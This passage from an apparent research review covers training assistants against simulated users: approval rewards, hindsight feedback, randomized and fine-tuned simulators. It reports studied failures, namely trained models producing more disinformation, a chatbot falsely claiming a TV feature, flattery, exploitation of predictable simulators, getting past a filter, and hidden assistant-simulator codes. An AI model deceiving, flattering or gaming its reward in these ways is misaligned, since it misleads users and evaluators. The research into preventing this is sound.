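| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
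| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Many of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance, such as the increase in Llama's misleading sales pitches from about 23 to 27. But harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons El and Zou made, which also covered populist rhetoric, encouragement of unsafe behaviour and a simpler training method. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts.

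El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches by Llama, one written before training and one after. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), and the simulated audience chose it 55.9% of the time. So on average, the simulation predicted approval very well.

Participants judged which pitch made them more likely to buy, though, not whether they were happy with the product. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and a reader of the pitch couldn't know this. False claims like this were too rare to explain why people preferred the trained model. The experiment shows that an improvement in approval can transfer to real people, but it provides no evidence that they benefit.

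### Rewarding a simulated emotion

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an emotional-support assistant by rewarding it for how a simulated person feels. DeepSeek-V3 plays people with a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply from the assistant, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message. The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100. Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because each change in the score follows from fixed reasoning steps, but each step still relies on a language model's guess about a person.

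Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so these results may partly reflect what that model responds to. According to Wang and colleagues, the simulator's scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. This supports using the score to measure empathy in ordinary conversations, but the score may be less accurate for replies from a model trained to raise it.

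A person can also feel better without their situation improving. During training, the assistant praised people and expressed deep empathy much more often, while advice remained rare. Comfort may be what someone needs after an argument with a friend, but someone who is afraid to open letters from the bank may end the conversation in a better mood and still not open them. However, the best-performing assistant also seems to have become better at giving advice, which lowered people's scores at the start of training but raised them by the end.

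Making approval harder to win didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues created more demanding users, who accepted 33% of the assistant's approaches instead of 52% and were more reserved about their feelings. In tests with equally demanding users, an assistant trained with them scored 44.7, while one trained with the easier users scored 59.6. This is probably because demanding users give an inexperienced assistant too little reward to learn from.

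### Outside judges and the simulator's own thoughts

An outside judge can notice things that a user would miss, such as the danger in advice that the user likes. But an assistant can satisfy a judge by making harmful behaviour look like good service, as the booking assistant did when it got past the filter. Good judges also need a lot of compute, because a large model has to read every conversation.

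*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) replaces the judge with the simulator's own hidden evaluation. Before each message, the simulator writes a private note containing a thought about the assistant's reply, a rating from 1 to 5, and whether the user wants to criticize or praise it. To create training data, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred these notes from what users typed next in real WildChat conversations. The messages provided little evidence for these inferences, because only 14% criticized the assistant and 1% praised it.

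The researchers compared the simulator's ratings with those of real people in 909 conversations about maths and document writing. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.40, depending on the size of the simulator, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-play simulators built on the same family of models. The simulator's ratings still leave most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

They then used the ratings to train a small assistant and measured how many requirements its answers met on WildBench:

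| Reward | Requirements met | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.8% | – |
| Small outside judge | 34.8% | – |
| Large outside judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Simulator's own ratings | 41.4% | 2.45 |

The simulator's own ratings worked as well as a large judge's and took less than half the computation. The difference between the two scores, 41.1% and 41.4%, is within the variation between test runs. A language model checked the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer this assistant.

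The instructions to Gemini limited the simulated user's private notes to things a person can check at a glance, such as the format or whether the reply covers every part of the request, and ruled out deep fact-checking. This makes the simulated user more realistic, since few people look up every figure, but it also means an invented statistic in the right format doesn't lower the reward.

### Checking the outcome

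Instead of rewarding approval, a developer can reward a result that a program can check. Wang and colleagues, in their paper with the bound on simulator error, score the assistant's last answer against the correct one. Their simulator also receives the correct answer to guide the conversation. They found that role-play simulators often accepted wrong answers or gave away the right one. An assistant can then get full marks by getting the simulated user to reveal the answer and repeating it, a tactic that would be useless to a real person who doesn't know the answer.

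Here the reward is correct and the problem is the simulated person's reaction, so a more realistic simulator is a sensible remedy. But it can't make up for anything the check leaves out, such as the customer's confirmation in τ-bench, unless customers' objections affect the score.

### Asking again after the consequences

Many results can't be checked during the conversation because they depend on what the person does next. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate the consequences before asking for feedback.

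In the main example, a customer needs a television with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. Only the shop's chatbot has information about which ones have it. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy and then judges the service. With hindsight, the customer finds out whether the purchase has the feature before judging the service.

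Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely says that one does, the customer buys it and immediately gives a rating of 5 out of 5. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing and gives a rating of 3. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the false claim. With hindsight, the customer learns the television's true resolution and lowers the 5 to a 1, so the honest answer gets the higher rating.

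Basing the reward on a simulated outcome instead of an immediate rating works because the rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can influence. The model that predicts the outcome can do so without reading the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. The predictions can be imperfect as long as their errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

Liang and colleagues scored the benefit to the customer as −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, and less if the customer paid more than necessary. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, simulated customers' average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the benefit fell to −0.71. When they trained it on hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the benefit was 0.18. The benefit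 was still 0.12 when the small assistant model predicted the outcomes instead of a model ten times its size.

They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who chose which questions to ask and received replies that the models had written in advance:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
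| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. The other rows are good evidence that hindsight training helps people more than training on immediate feedback, at least in a pretend shop where nobody spends their own money. The experiment didn't include the original model, so it can't show how much people gained or lost from either kind of training.

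Hindsight also covers only the consequences that the customer learns about. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned a suitable one for $950 but not another for $770. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher and found that it had adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain even in hindsight. Showing the customer the details of every product would prevent this, but people rarely get such complete information in real life.

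Consequences that arrive late are another difficulty. Liang and colleagues prove that if feedback comes after *N* steps of consequences, the estimated difference in benefit between two assistants is wrong by at most

γ^(*N* + 1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ (gamma) is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A bad television reveals itself quickly. If flattery gradually makes someone worse at judging their own work, the simulation might have to cover years.

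### Does a more realistic simulator solve the problem?

Liang and colleagues also compared their simulated customers with real people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people in each. The simulator preferred the same chatbot as the majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's with 95% accuracy. Yet training on its immediate preferences produced a deceptive assistant. Ten scenarios is a small test, since a simulator that agrees with the majority 75% of the time would still match all ten in about 6% of cases. But El and Zou's simulated audience also predicted people's approval closely, and false claims still became more common in most of their tests.

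Greater realism can even strengthen the incentive to flatter. Suppose someone asks about a business plan with a serious flaw:

| Reply | Rating from an overly generous simulator | Rating from people, or from a perfect simulator | Benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Honest criticism | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The generous simulator rates both replies equally, so training on its ratings doesn't favour either. The perfect simulator gives the same ratings as people, so the sim-to-real gap in ratings is zero. It rates praise two points higher than the other reply, and training on its ratings produces a model that flatters.

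Williams and colleagues expect that many people in therapy would rate difficult truths above flattery, and a realistic simulator would reward honesty towards them. But a realistic population also includes people who are easily led, and the 2% experiment suggests that an assistant can learn to single them out. Leaving these people out of the simulation would remove the incentive to do this, but the assistant would get no practice in helping them.

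Simulated people who are easily misled can be useful if the reward depends on what happens to them. In the television example, hindsight penalizes a false claim because the customer believes it and buys the wrong product. If simulated customers ignored the chatbot, they would make the same purchase either way, and training wouldn't penalize the false claim.

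## Randomization: training against many different simulated people

A robot simulator never gets the friction of a floor or the weight of a tool exactly right, so roboticists often train robots in many slightly different simulators, hoping the real world will look like one more variation. They call this domain randomization, and several groups have tried the same thing with simulated users.

### How roboticists do it

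At the start of each training episode, the program draws a set of physical properties ξ (xi), such as mass, friction and delay, from a probability distribution *p*(ξ). The robot then acts in a simulator with those properties. Training looks for the policy with the highest average score:

best policy = the policy that maximizes E[ score in the simulator with properties ξ ], with ξ drawn from *p*(ξ)

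Training in a single simulator is the special case in which *p* gives all its probability to one set of properties. The robot doesn't receive ξ, so it has to act in a way that works for most values of ξ or infer ξ from what happens.

Randomization first succeeded in vision. In 2017, as *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) recounts, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on synthetic images, with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues randomized the physics instead and trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. Their policy had a memory, so it could adjust to how the puck had just moved.

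In work on a four-legged robot the same year, randomizing the physics was not enough. The researchers first had to build a better model of the motors, then randomize only what they were still unsure about.

OpenAI trained its robot hand, which manipulated a Rubik's Cube in 2019, with a version of randomization that adjusts its ranges automatically. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that training starts from calibrated real-world values and regularly tests the policy at the edges of each range. The range widens if the policy does well at an edge and narrows if it does badly. But ranges can widen only for the properties that engineers chose to vary.

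Many projects still draw uniformly from a fixed range. According to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026), the most advanced methods use real-world data to adjust the range during training. *Physical AI* adds that varying only the images can't correct errors in the physics. This limitation also matters for simulated users.

### Ranges that are too wide or in the wrong place

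A very wide range of simulated conditions can make a policy overcautious. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for walking fast on a dry floor and 0 on ice, where it falls. Walking slowly earns 6 points on either. A robot that can feel the floor might start slowly and then adjust, which earns 9 points on a dry floor and 5.5 on ice.

| Icy floors in training | Always fast | Always slow | Start slowly, then adjust |
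|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.65 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.25 |

If half of the training floors are icy, a robot that can't feel the floor learns to walk slowly everywhere. In a building with only dry floors, it earns 6 points out of a possible 10. A robot that can feel the floor loses only one point. For an assistant, asking a clarifying question is the equivalent of feeling the floor. Training with too wide a range of simulated users could teach it to ask everyone clarifying questions, including people whose requests were already clear.

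The range also has to include the real world, and give it enough weight. For each kind of user, let the loss be the difference between the trained assistant's score and the best score that any assistant could reach with that kind. If each simulated kind reacts as its real counterpart does, then

average loss with people ≤ κ × average loss in training

where κ (kappa) is the largest factor by which any kind of user is more common among people than in training. It plays the same role as the coverage constant in the work of Dann and colleagues. Suppose the average loss in training is 2 points, and impatient users make up 20% of people but 2% of simulated users. Then κ is 10, and the assistant could lose up to 20 points on average with people. If impatient users are missing from training altogether, there is no limit of this kind. An assistant may still cope with people slightly outside the range,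 but nothing guarantees it.

### What corresponds to friction in a person?

Friction determines how the floor responds to a step, whereas texture only affects how it looks. Liu and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into observation, action, transition and reward, and propose both kinds of variation for agents built on language models. For observations, they suggest typos and paraphrases that leave the correct action unchanged. For transitions, they suggest variations such as software tools that time out or return incomplete data.

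With simulated users, a typo is like a texture. The counterpart of friction is anything that changes how a user responds to the same reply. Developers can vary at least seven things:

| Property | Possible variation | Effect on the user's reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Chance of leaving after each unresolved turn | Limits how many questions the assistant can ask |
| Knowledge | Whether the user could spot a mistake | Decides whether a false claim meets an objection |
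| Willingness to disclose | Number of details per message | Decides whether the assistant has to ask |
| Language variety | Dialect, typos, fragments | Usually small |
| Persona | Age, job, temperament | Depends on what the model infers from the description |
| Underlying model | GPT, Gemini, Qwen | Changes many reactions at once, in ways nobody chose |
| Sampling temperature | 0.1 or 1.0 | Changes how often less likely reactions occur |

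The first three are the closest to friction, but developers usually try to control them through the persona, as in one of the simulators that Suh and colleagues trained with. A persona prompt may change what the simulated user says without much changing how they react. For example, a model told to play an impatient retired teacher can write "Look, I haven't got all day" and then patiently answer five questions in a row. The description gives the model plenty of information about tone but doesn't specify which reply would make this person give up.

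Some evidence for this comes from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), which had a language model write ten personas for each customer-service task. It used most of the behaviour scores from Zhou and colleagues' study, where a score of 100 means the same overall rate as people. In retail tasks, the personas raised the scores for communication style from 24.0 to 29.5 and for reactions to errors from 23.3 to 25.2. In a test that included airline tasks, style also improved slightly, but reactions to errors fell from 54.4 to 32.9.

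It is also hard to change one property of a simulated person without changing others, whereas an engineer can double the friction in a physics simulation and leave gravity unchanged. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, point out that language models learn from observational data, in which characteristics occur together. Changing one condition of a simulated experiment can therefore shift other, hidden attributes of the simulated users, an effect they call user drift. A developer who asks for impatient users might get users who are also younger or less knowledgeable, and an assistant could learn to treat impatience as a sign of ignorance.

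Switching the underlying model gives even less control, and the results of Mehri and colleagues suggest it may add little variety. Choosing a larger or smaller model doesn't control difficulty either. In an exploratory experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* trained assistants with either gpt-oss-20b or the larger gpt-oss-120b as the simulated user. After four passes through the training tasks, each assistant did better with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed.

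### Instructions that produce caricatures

Written instructions can also push a simulated user's behaviour outside the range seen in real people. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this directive amplification. A model told to play an angry customer may add stage directions such as "sniffling", or present its complaints as a neatly structured set of requests. The same instruction also produces very different behaviour in different models.

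The original tasks in τ-bench contain directives of this kind. Zhu and colleagues removed them but kept the tasks, and had six models play the customers. GPT-4.1 was the assistant throughout. These are its success rates on the 114 retail tasks:

| Model playing the customer | With directives | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 77.2% | 16.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.5% | 63.2% | 9.7 |
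| Claude 3 Sonnet | 65.8% | 72.8% | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.1% | 50.9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.4% | 77.2% | 1.8 |

With this many tasks, chance could explain differences of a few points, but probably not the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. On the 50 airline tasks, removing the directives made almost no difference on average. A developer who randomizes over a list of personas therefore doesn't know what range of behaviour the assistant will meet, because that range depends on the model and may include behaviour that no real person would show.

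Zhu and colleagues try to avoid caricature by showing the model how strongly to express each trait. They built 7,275 profiles of individual users from WildChat. Each profile contains up to 15 commands, such as writing "hmm" when hesitating, and quotes messages in which the user did so. They report that commands alone can produce caricature, while the quotations keep the trait at about its real strength.

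A language model then compared simulated conversations with the real ones on five aspects of behaviour. With the profiles, the share of matches rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Writing style remained the hardest to copy, though its share rose from 6.2% to 26.2%. Some exaggeration remained. In conversations about technology, the match for technical knowledge fell from 99% to 89% because instructions to use technical terms accurately made the simulated users too expert.

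Assistants were less successful with these users than with users who had no persona. The difference on retail tasks was 3.5 points, half the average effect of the hand-written directives. Zhu and colleagues only evaluated existing assistants, so it is still unknown how useful the profiles would be for varying the simulated users in training.

### Difficult users

Another way to get a reaction that works like friction is to write a rule for it. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, add four kinds of difficult behaviour to a cooperative simulator:

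- Some users ask for things the assistant can't do, such as reserving a window seat through a booking system that has no seat selection.
- Some wander off the subject and complain if the assistant ignores what they said.
- Impatient users may get angry when the assistant reports a failure, or when they have provided everything it needs and it still hasn't finished. Each such event makes anger more likely, and a user who has become angry stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.
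- Some send very short messages, such as "Book train, 2", or press send too early and write "I want to res".

A separate program tracks which details the user has given and makes sure the assistant eventually gets them all, so every task remains solvable and only the conversation is difficult. The impatience rule is much closer to friction than an instruction to be impatient is, because the user doesn't get angry if the assistant resolves the request quickly. A developer could draw the probability of anger from a range for each conversation. The rules are still guesses about people, though they draw on marketing research and logs of real conversations.

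Shim and colleagues found that all of these behaviours made it harder for assistants to complete tasks. They also trained small models only on cooperative users, which improved the models' results with cooperative users far more than with difficult ones. This shows a drawback of leaving difficult users out of training.

*Not Every User Says It All* (October 2026) tested whether training with incomplete messages from simulated users helps, and mostly found no benefit. Prompting the simulator to be vague would also have changed what the user knows and wants, so Bao and colleagues let the simulated customer speak normally and replaced each sentence with "[inaudible]" at a fixed probability before it reached the assistant. The customer doesn't know what was lost, much like a real person who believes they were clear. This method lets the loss rate vary while everything else stays the same.

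They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO and tested every assistant at every loss rate. One benchmark was the retail part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and the other was ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Sentences lost in training | τ²-bench, none lost | 20% lost | 40% lost | ToolWOZ, none lost | 20% lost | 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
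| None | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |

On τ²-bench, the assistant trained with perfectly clear users did best at every loss rate. On ToolWOZ, some of the others did up to 2.5 points better when sentences were missing, but that is within the noise, since three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. Mixing the loss rates, the closest match to domain randomization, didn't help beyond this noise either. With a smaller model, mixing lowered the ToolWOZ score by about 11 points when users were clear. The wide range of training conditions may have caused this drop, although the smaller model's training was unstable.

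One possible reason is that the assistants lacked the skill that difficult users were supposed to teach, and the reward did too little to help them learn it. A prompt made the assistant ask questions five times as often after a lost sentence, but success barely changed because the assistant still didn't recognize which detail was missing. GRPO gives every turn equal credit, so a well-chosen question gets no more credit than the failed search before it.

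Bao and colleagues then had the assistant write down, before each action, what the task required, what was missing and what it had tried. Their new algorithm, STAGPO, compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. It raised the smaller model's success on ToolWOZ to 76.8%, compared with 72.0% for GRPO, after a short round of supervised training and with 40% of sentences lost. The assistant benefited from training with difficult users once it could learn which of its turns had helped. All the users in these tests were simulated, so we don't know whether real people would benefit.

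### Searching for realistic personas

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* introduces Persona Policies, a method that automatically searches for a realistic range of simulated people by evolving a short program that writes personas. In each round, the program produces several personas for a task, a model plays them in conversations with an assistant, and a scoring program compares those conversations with recorded human ones. A language model then edits the persona-writing program, and the search keeps the better versions.

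The score has two parts. One is the probability that a simple classifier labels the simulated user as human, based on 19 measures such as message length and the rate of objections. The other is coverage, which is high if every human conversation has a similar simulated one and vice versa. Without coverage, the search could settle on a single convincing character, or on strange behaviour that the classifier mislabels as human.

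| Retail tasks | Classifier's probability of human | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| No personas | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Ten personas from a single prompt | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Personas after the search | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The search optimized these numbers, so they favour the method to some extent. But 16 annotators who didn't know which users were real judged 80.4% of the evolved users to be human, compared with 80.0% of actual people and 46.5% of users without a persona.

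The search started with descriptions of a person's general traits, such as terse or sceptical, and moved towards rules about reactions. The successful programs produced instructions for specific moments in the conversation, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering one question at a time.

The researchers then trained two versions of the assistant Gemma-4-31B on equal amounts of data from successful conversations. One version's conversations all came from the ordinary simulator, while the other's were a mixture that included the evolved personas. Thirty-six people had 239 conversations with the two versions.

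| | Ordinary simulator | With evolved personas |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Conversations with unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per conversation | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The paper's 23% gain in completed tasks is relative, and the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points. If each assistant had about half of the conversations, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so chance could explain it. The result looks stronger when the assistants are compared within tasks, where the odds of success were about twice as high for the one with more varied training. The fall in unwanted actions is consistent with the longer conversations, because an assistant that checks more before acting would produce both.

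This is encouraging evidence that the benefits of training against varied simulated people transfer to real people. However, the assistants were trained to imitate successful conversations, without reinforcement learning, so they had no opportunity to search for replies that exploit the simulator.

### Simulator collapse

A lack of variety does more damage in reinforcement learning, because the assistant adapts to whatever the simulator usually does. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) calls the result simulator collapse. Because the simulator is mode-collapsed, the assistant learns a narrow strategy that exploits the simulator's most typical response and works poorly with other simulators and with people.

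This can happen even if the simulator makes no bizarre errors. In an invented example, an assistant asks people to donate to a charity. Half of real people donate if they hear a moving story, and the other half donate if they see how the charity spends its money. An assistant that always tells the story succeeds with 50% of people. One that first asks what the person cares about succeeds with 90%, and the other 10% lose interest.

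Now suppose the simulator plays the first kind of person 98% of the time. Always telling the story succeeds in 98% of simulated conversations, while asking first succeeds in 90%. Training therefore removes the question, and success with real people drops to 50%. Asking first does better in training only if the more common kind makes up less than 90% of simulated users.

GRPO can make this hard to undo. Once the assistant tells the same story in every attempt in a group and succeeds each time, all the attempts get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from them. Yu and colleagues found that the variety in the assistant's behaviour collapses when it trains with one simulator.

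An easy remedy is to raise the simulator's sampling temperature. If a model has probabilities *q* for its options, sampling at temperature *T* makes each option's probability proportional to *q*^(1/*T*). Suppose a model would continue politely with probability 98% and curtly with 2%. At a temperature of 0.1, the curt continuation practically never occurs, while at 2 its probability is 12.5%. But the same formula applies to every word, so a high temperature also produces more nonsense.

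In *LOGIGEN*, the assistant from the low-temperature run learned to exploit its predictable simulator. It kept its high scores when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, as in training. With GPT-4.1 as the user, its retail score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, and the assistant from the high-temperature run eventually overtook it. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed this decline and chosen the low-temperature assistant.

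Temperature doesn't always matter. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to simulate people in four studies of digital health programmes. Temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 generally led to equally good policies and equally accurate predictions of people's reactions. Those policies came from a fixed sample of simulated reactions, which may have limited their ability to exploit a predictable user. Raising the temperature also can't produce reactions to which the model assigns almost no probability.

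Yu and colleagues' first solution, Verbalized Sampling, adds variety by sampling whole messages. The simulator writes several possible responses with a probability for each, and one is drawn at random as the user's message. After a proposed refund, for instance, it might list "ok thanks" at 50%, "how long does that take" at 30% and "no, I wanted an exchange" at 20%. A mode-collapsed model asked for one message nearly always writes the most typical one, but even a typical list of messages contains some variety. The method requires no further training of the simulator, but the probabilities are still the model's guesses about people.

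The second solution, co-training, trains the assistant and a population of simulators at the same time. A trick that works on one simulator may fail on another, or stop working later in training as the simulators change.

Yu and colleagues tested both solutions on persuading people to donate to charity, on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench and on CooperBench, a benchmark for cooperation. With simulators not used in training, Verbalized Sampling raised success by up to 9% compared with training on a single simulator, and co-training raised it by up to 14%. More importantly, the researchers found a similar gain in a study with real people.

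That makes this the most direct evidence that training an assistant by reinforcement learning against varied simulators helps it deal with people. It shows that varied training beats narrow training, which is a separate question from whether the trained assistant beats the original. Training with one fixed simulator is still common. *MIMESIS*, published two months later, freezes its simulator while the assistant learns.

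### Private conventions

If co-training rewards both the simulators and the assistant when a task succeeds, they could also develop signals that real people don't share. For example, simulated customers might open with "Hello there" when they want a refund and "Hi" when they want an exchange. The assistant would learn to act on the greeting without asking what the customer wants, and a real customer who wrote "Hi" would get an exchange they never asked for.

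Rewarding the simulators for the assistant's success encourages such codes. Rewarding them for its failures would discourage the codes but could produce unrealistically difficult customers. A reward for resembling real users avoids both problems if resemblance is measured well.

A large population offers some protection, since a code is useful only if many partners share it. Researchers who train programs to play cooperative games with strangers use varied partners for a similar reason (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Population Training for Zero-Shot Coordination*). But in co-training, every simulator learns alongside the same assistant, so one code could spread through the whole population. Developers can also penalize simulators for moving too far from their original language. This would suppress strange expressions, but a code could still use ordinary ones, such as the choice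 between "Hi" and "Hello there".

The best reply to the objection is that Yu and colleagues also found a gain with unfamiliar simulators and with people. Neither had learned any code from training, so a gain that depended on one would have disappeared. The average result could still be good if the assistant had learned a few harmful conventions, particularly if they only affect rare situations. A developer could look for them by having another model reword the simulated customers' messages without changing their meaning. If the assistant then makes more mistakes, it was probably relying on the wording.

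## System identification: fitting the simulator to human conversations

Developers randomize a simulator because they don't know how people behave. If they have recordings of real conversations, they can instead fit the simulator to them. Roboticists call this system identification and often do it before randomizing. For the four-legged robot, they first needed a better model of its motors.

### Fitting a robot simulator

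An engineer sends the real robot a series of commands and records how it moves. The simulator then runs the same commands with a guess at the robot's physical properties ξ, such as mass and friction. An algorithm adjusts the guess until the simulated movement is as close as possible to the recording:

fitted ξ = the ξ that minimizes the sum over *t* of (recorded state at time *t* − simulated state at time *t*)²

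The engineer then retrains the controller in the fitted simulator.

A good fit doesn't prove that the properties are right, because different combinations can produce the same movement. Suppose a robot pushes a box with a force of 10 newtons and the box accelerates at 3 m/s². Its acceleration is the force divided by its mass, minus the friction coefficient times gravity (about 10 m/s²). A 2 kg box with a coefficient of 0.2 fits this motion, since 10/2 − 2 = 3. So does a 2.5 kg box with a coefficient of 0.1, since 10/2.5 − 1 = 3. Repeating the same push won't distinguish the two boxes. But if training produces a controller that pushes with 20 newtons, the first box accelerates at 8 m/s² and the second at 7 m/s².

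The engineer can solve this by recording pushes of different strengths. If that isn't possible, the remaining option is to randomize over only the combinations that fit the recording.

### Fitting a user simulator

For conversations, the recordings are chat logs, and the adjustable properties are the weights of a language model. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the messages that real users wrote as likely as possible. This is the same as minimizing

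loss = − sum over *t* of log *p*(*u_t* | *g*, *h_t*)

where *u_t* is the user's real message at turn *t*, *g* is the user's goal, and *h_t* is the conversation up to that point, including the assistant's latest reply.

The loss is lowest when the simulator's probabilities match people's. Suppose that at a particular point in a conversation, 30% of people complain and 70% say thanks. A simulator that complains 2% of the time has an average loss of 1.19, while one that complains 30% of the time has the minimum loss of 0.61. Fine-tuning therefore works against mode collapse, because a simulator that nearly always gives the typical response has a high loss on the other 30%. The excess loss above the minimum, here 0.58, also limits the simulator error δ from the earlier bound, because δ is at most √(2 × excess loss). This limit holds only for conversations like those in the log.

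In robotics, the engineer compares whole simulated movements with the recording, whereas fine-tuning trains the simulator to predict one message at a time from a real conversation history. The simulator is never trained on conversations in which it wrote the earlier messages, so when it generates a whole conversation, a small oddity in the second message can lead to a larger one in the fifth.

The same log can also fit different mixes of users. If the assistant never checks whether people have understood, a confused person who types "ok thanks" and gives up looks just like a satisfied one. The log fits equally well whether 2% or 30% of the people who type this are confused, but those two populations would respond very differently to an assistant that asks whether a step made sense. More conversations with the same assistant wouldn't help tell them apart. The developer needs logs from assistants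 that behave in different ways, which WildChat hardly provides because it covers only two families of chatbot.

Early evidence that fitting helps was indirect. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o assist simulated users with coding and maths. It succeeded in 74.6% of conversations when a prompted assistant model played the user, but in only 57.4% when their fine-tuned UserLM did. UserLM's users were harder to help, but this alone doesn't show that they were closer to real people, because unrealistically confusing users would also lower the success rate.

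### Changing only the simulator

In May 2026, Suh and colleagues published a more direct test. They trained several copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judges, scoring rubric and algorithm. Only the simulator was different. Four simulators, all built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, formed the main comparison:

- a role-play simulator that wrote all of the user's messages,
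- a role-play simulator that took over after a real person's opening message,
- a role-play simulator with a randomly drawn persona prompt, and
- a simulator fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat.

They first tested the assistants on WildBench, which has 1,024 conversations. Each comes with a checklist of about 11 items, such as whether the reply acknowledges that the user disliked all but one of the suggested TV shows. Three language models not used in the training applied the checklists. An assistant wins a comparison if it satisfies more items than its opponent. The win rates are accurate to within about 3 points.

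| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Losses to the assistant from the fine-tuned simulator | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.4% | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 55.4% | 63.9% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real opening | 59.9% | 60.0% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 58.5% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | – | 61.5% |

The fine-tuned simulator produced the best assistant. Measured by checklist items, plain role-play achieved about a quarter of the fine-tuned simulator's gain and role-play with personas achieved almost two thirds, so a developer without any human conversations would still benefit from adding personas.

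The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with plain role-play by the most in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). They didn't differ significantly in maths and coding. Compared with the untrained assistant, the first assistant improved most in neutrality and cultural sensitivity, specific detail and clarity, while numerical accuracy and code correctness didn't change significantly. The simulator can't teach a small model mathematics it doesn't know, so these results are what one would expect if practice with realistic users mainly teaches an assistant how to deal with them.

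Suh and colleagues then varied the model behind the simulator:

| Simulator | Model | Wins against the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with personas | Qwen2.5, 14B | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Role-play with personas | Qwen3, 14B | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Role-play with personas | Qwen3, 32B | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 7B | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 14B | 68.4% | 61.5% |
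| Fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, 32B | 75.0% | 64.8% |

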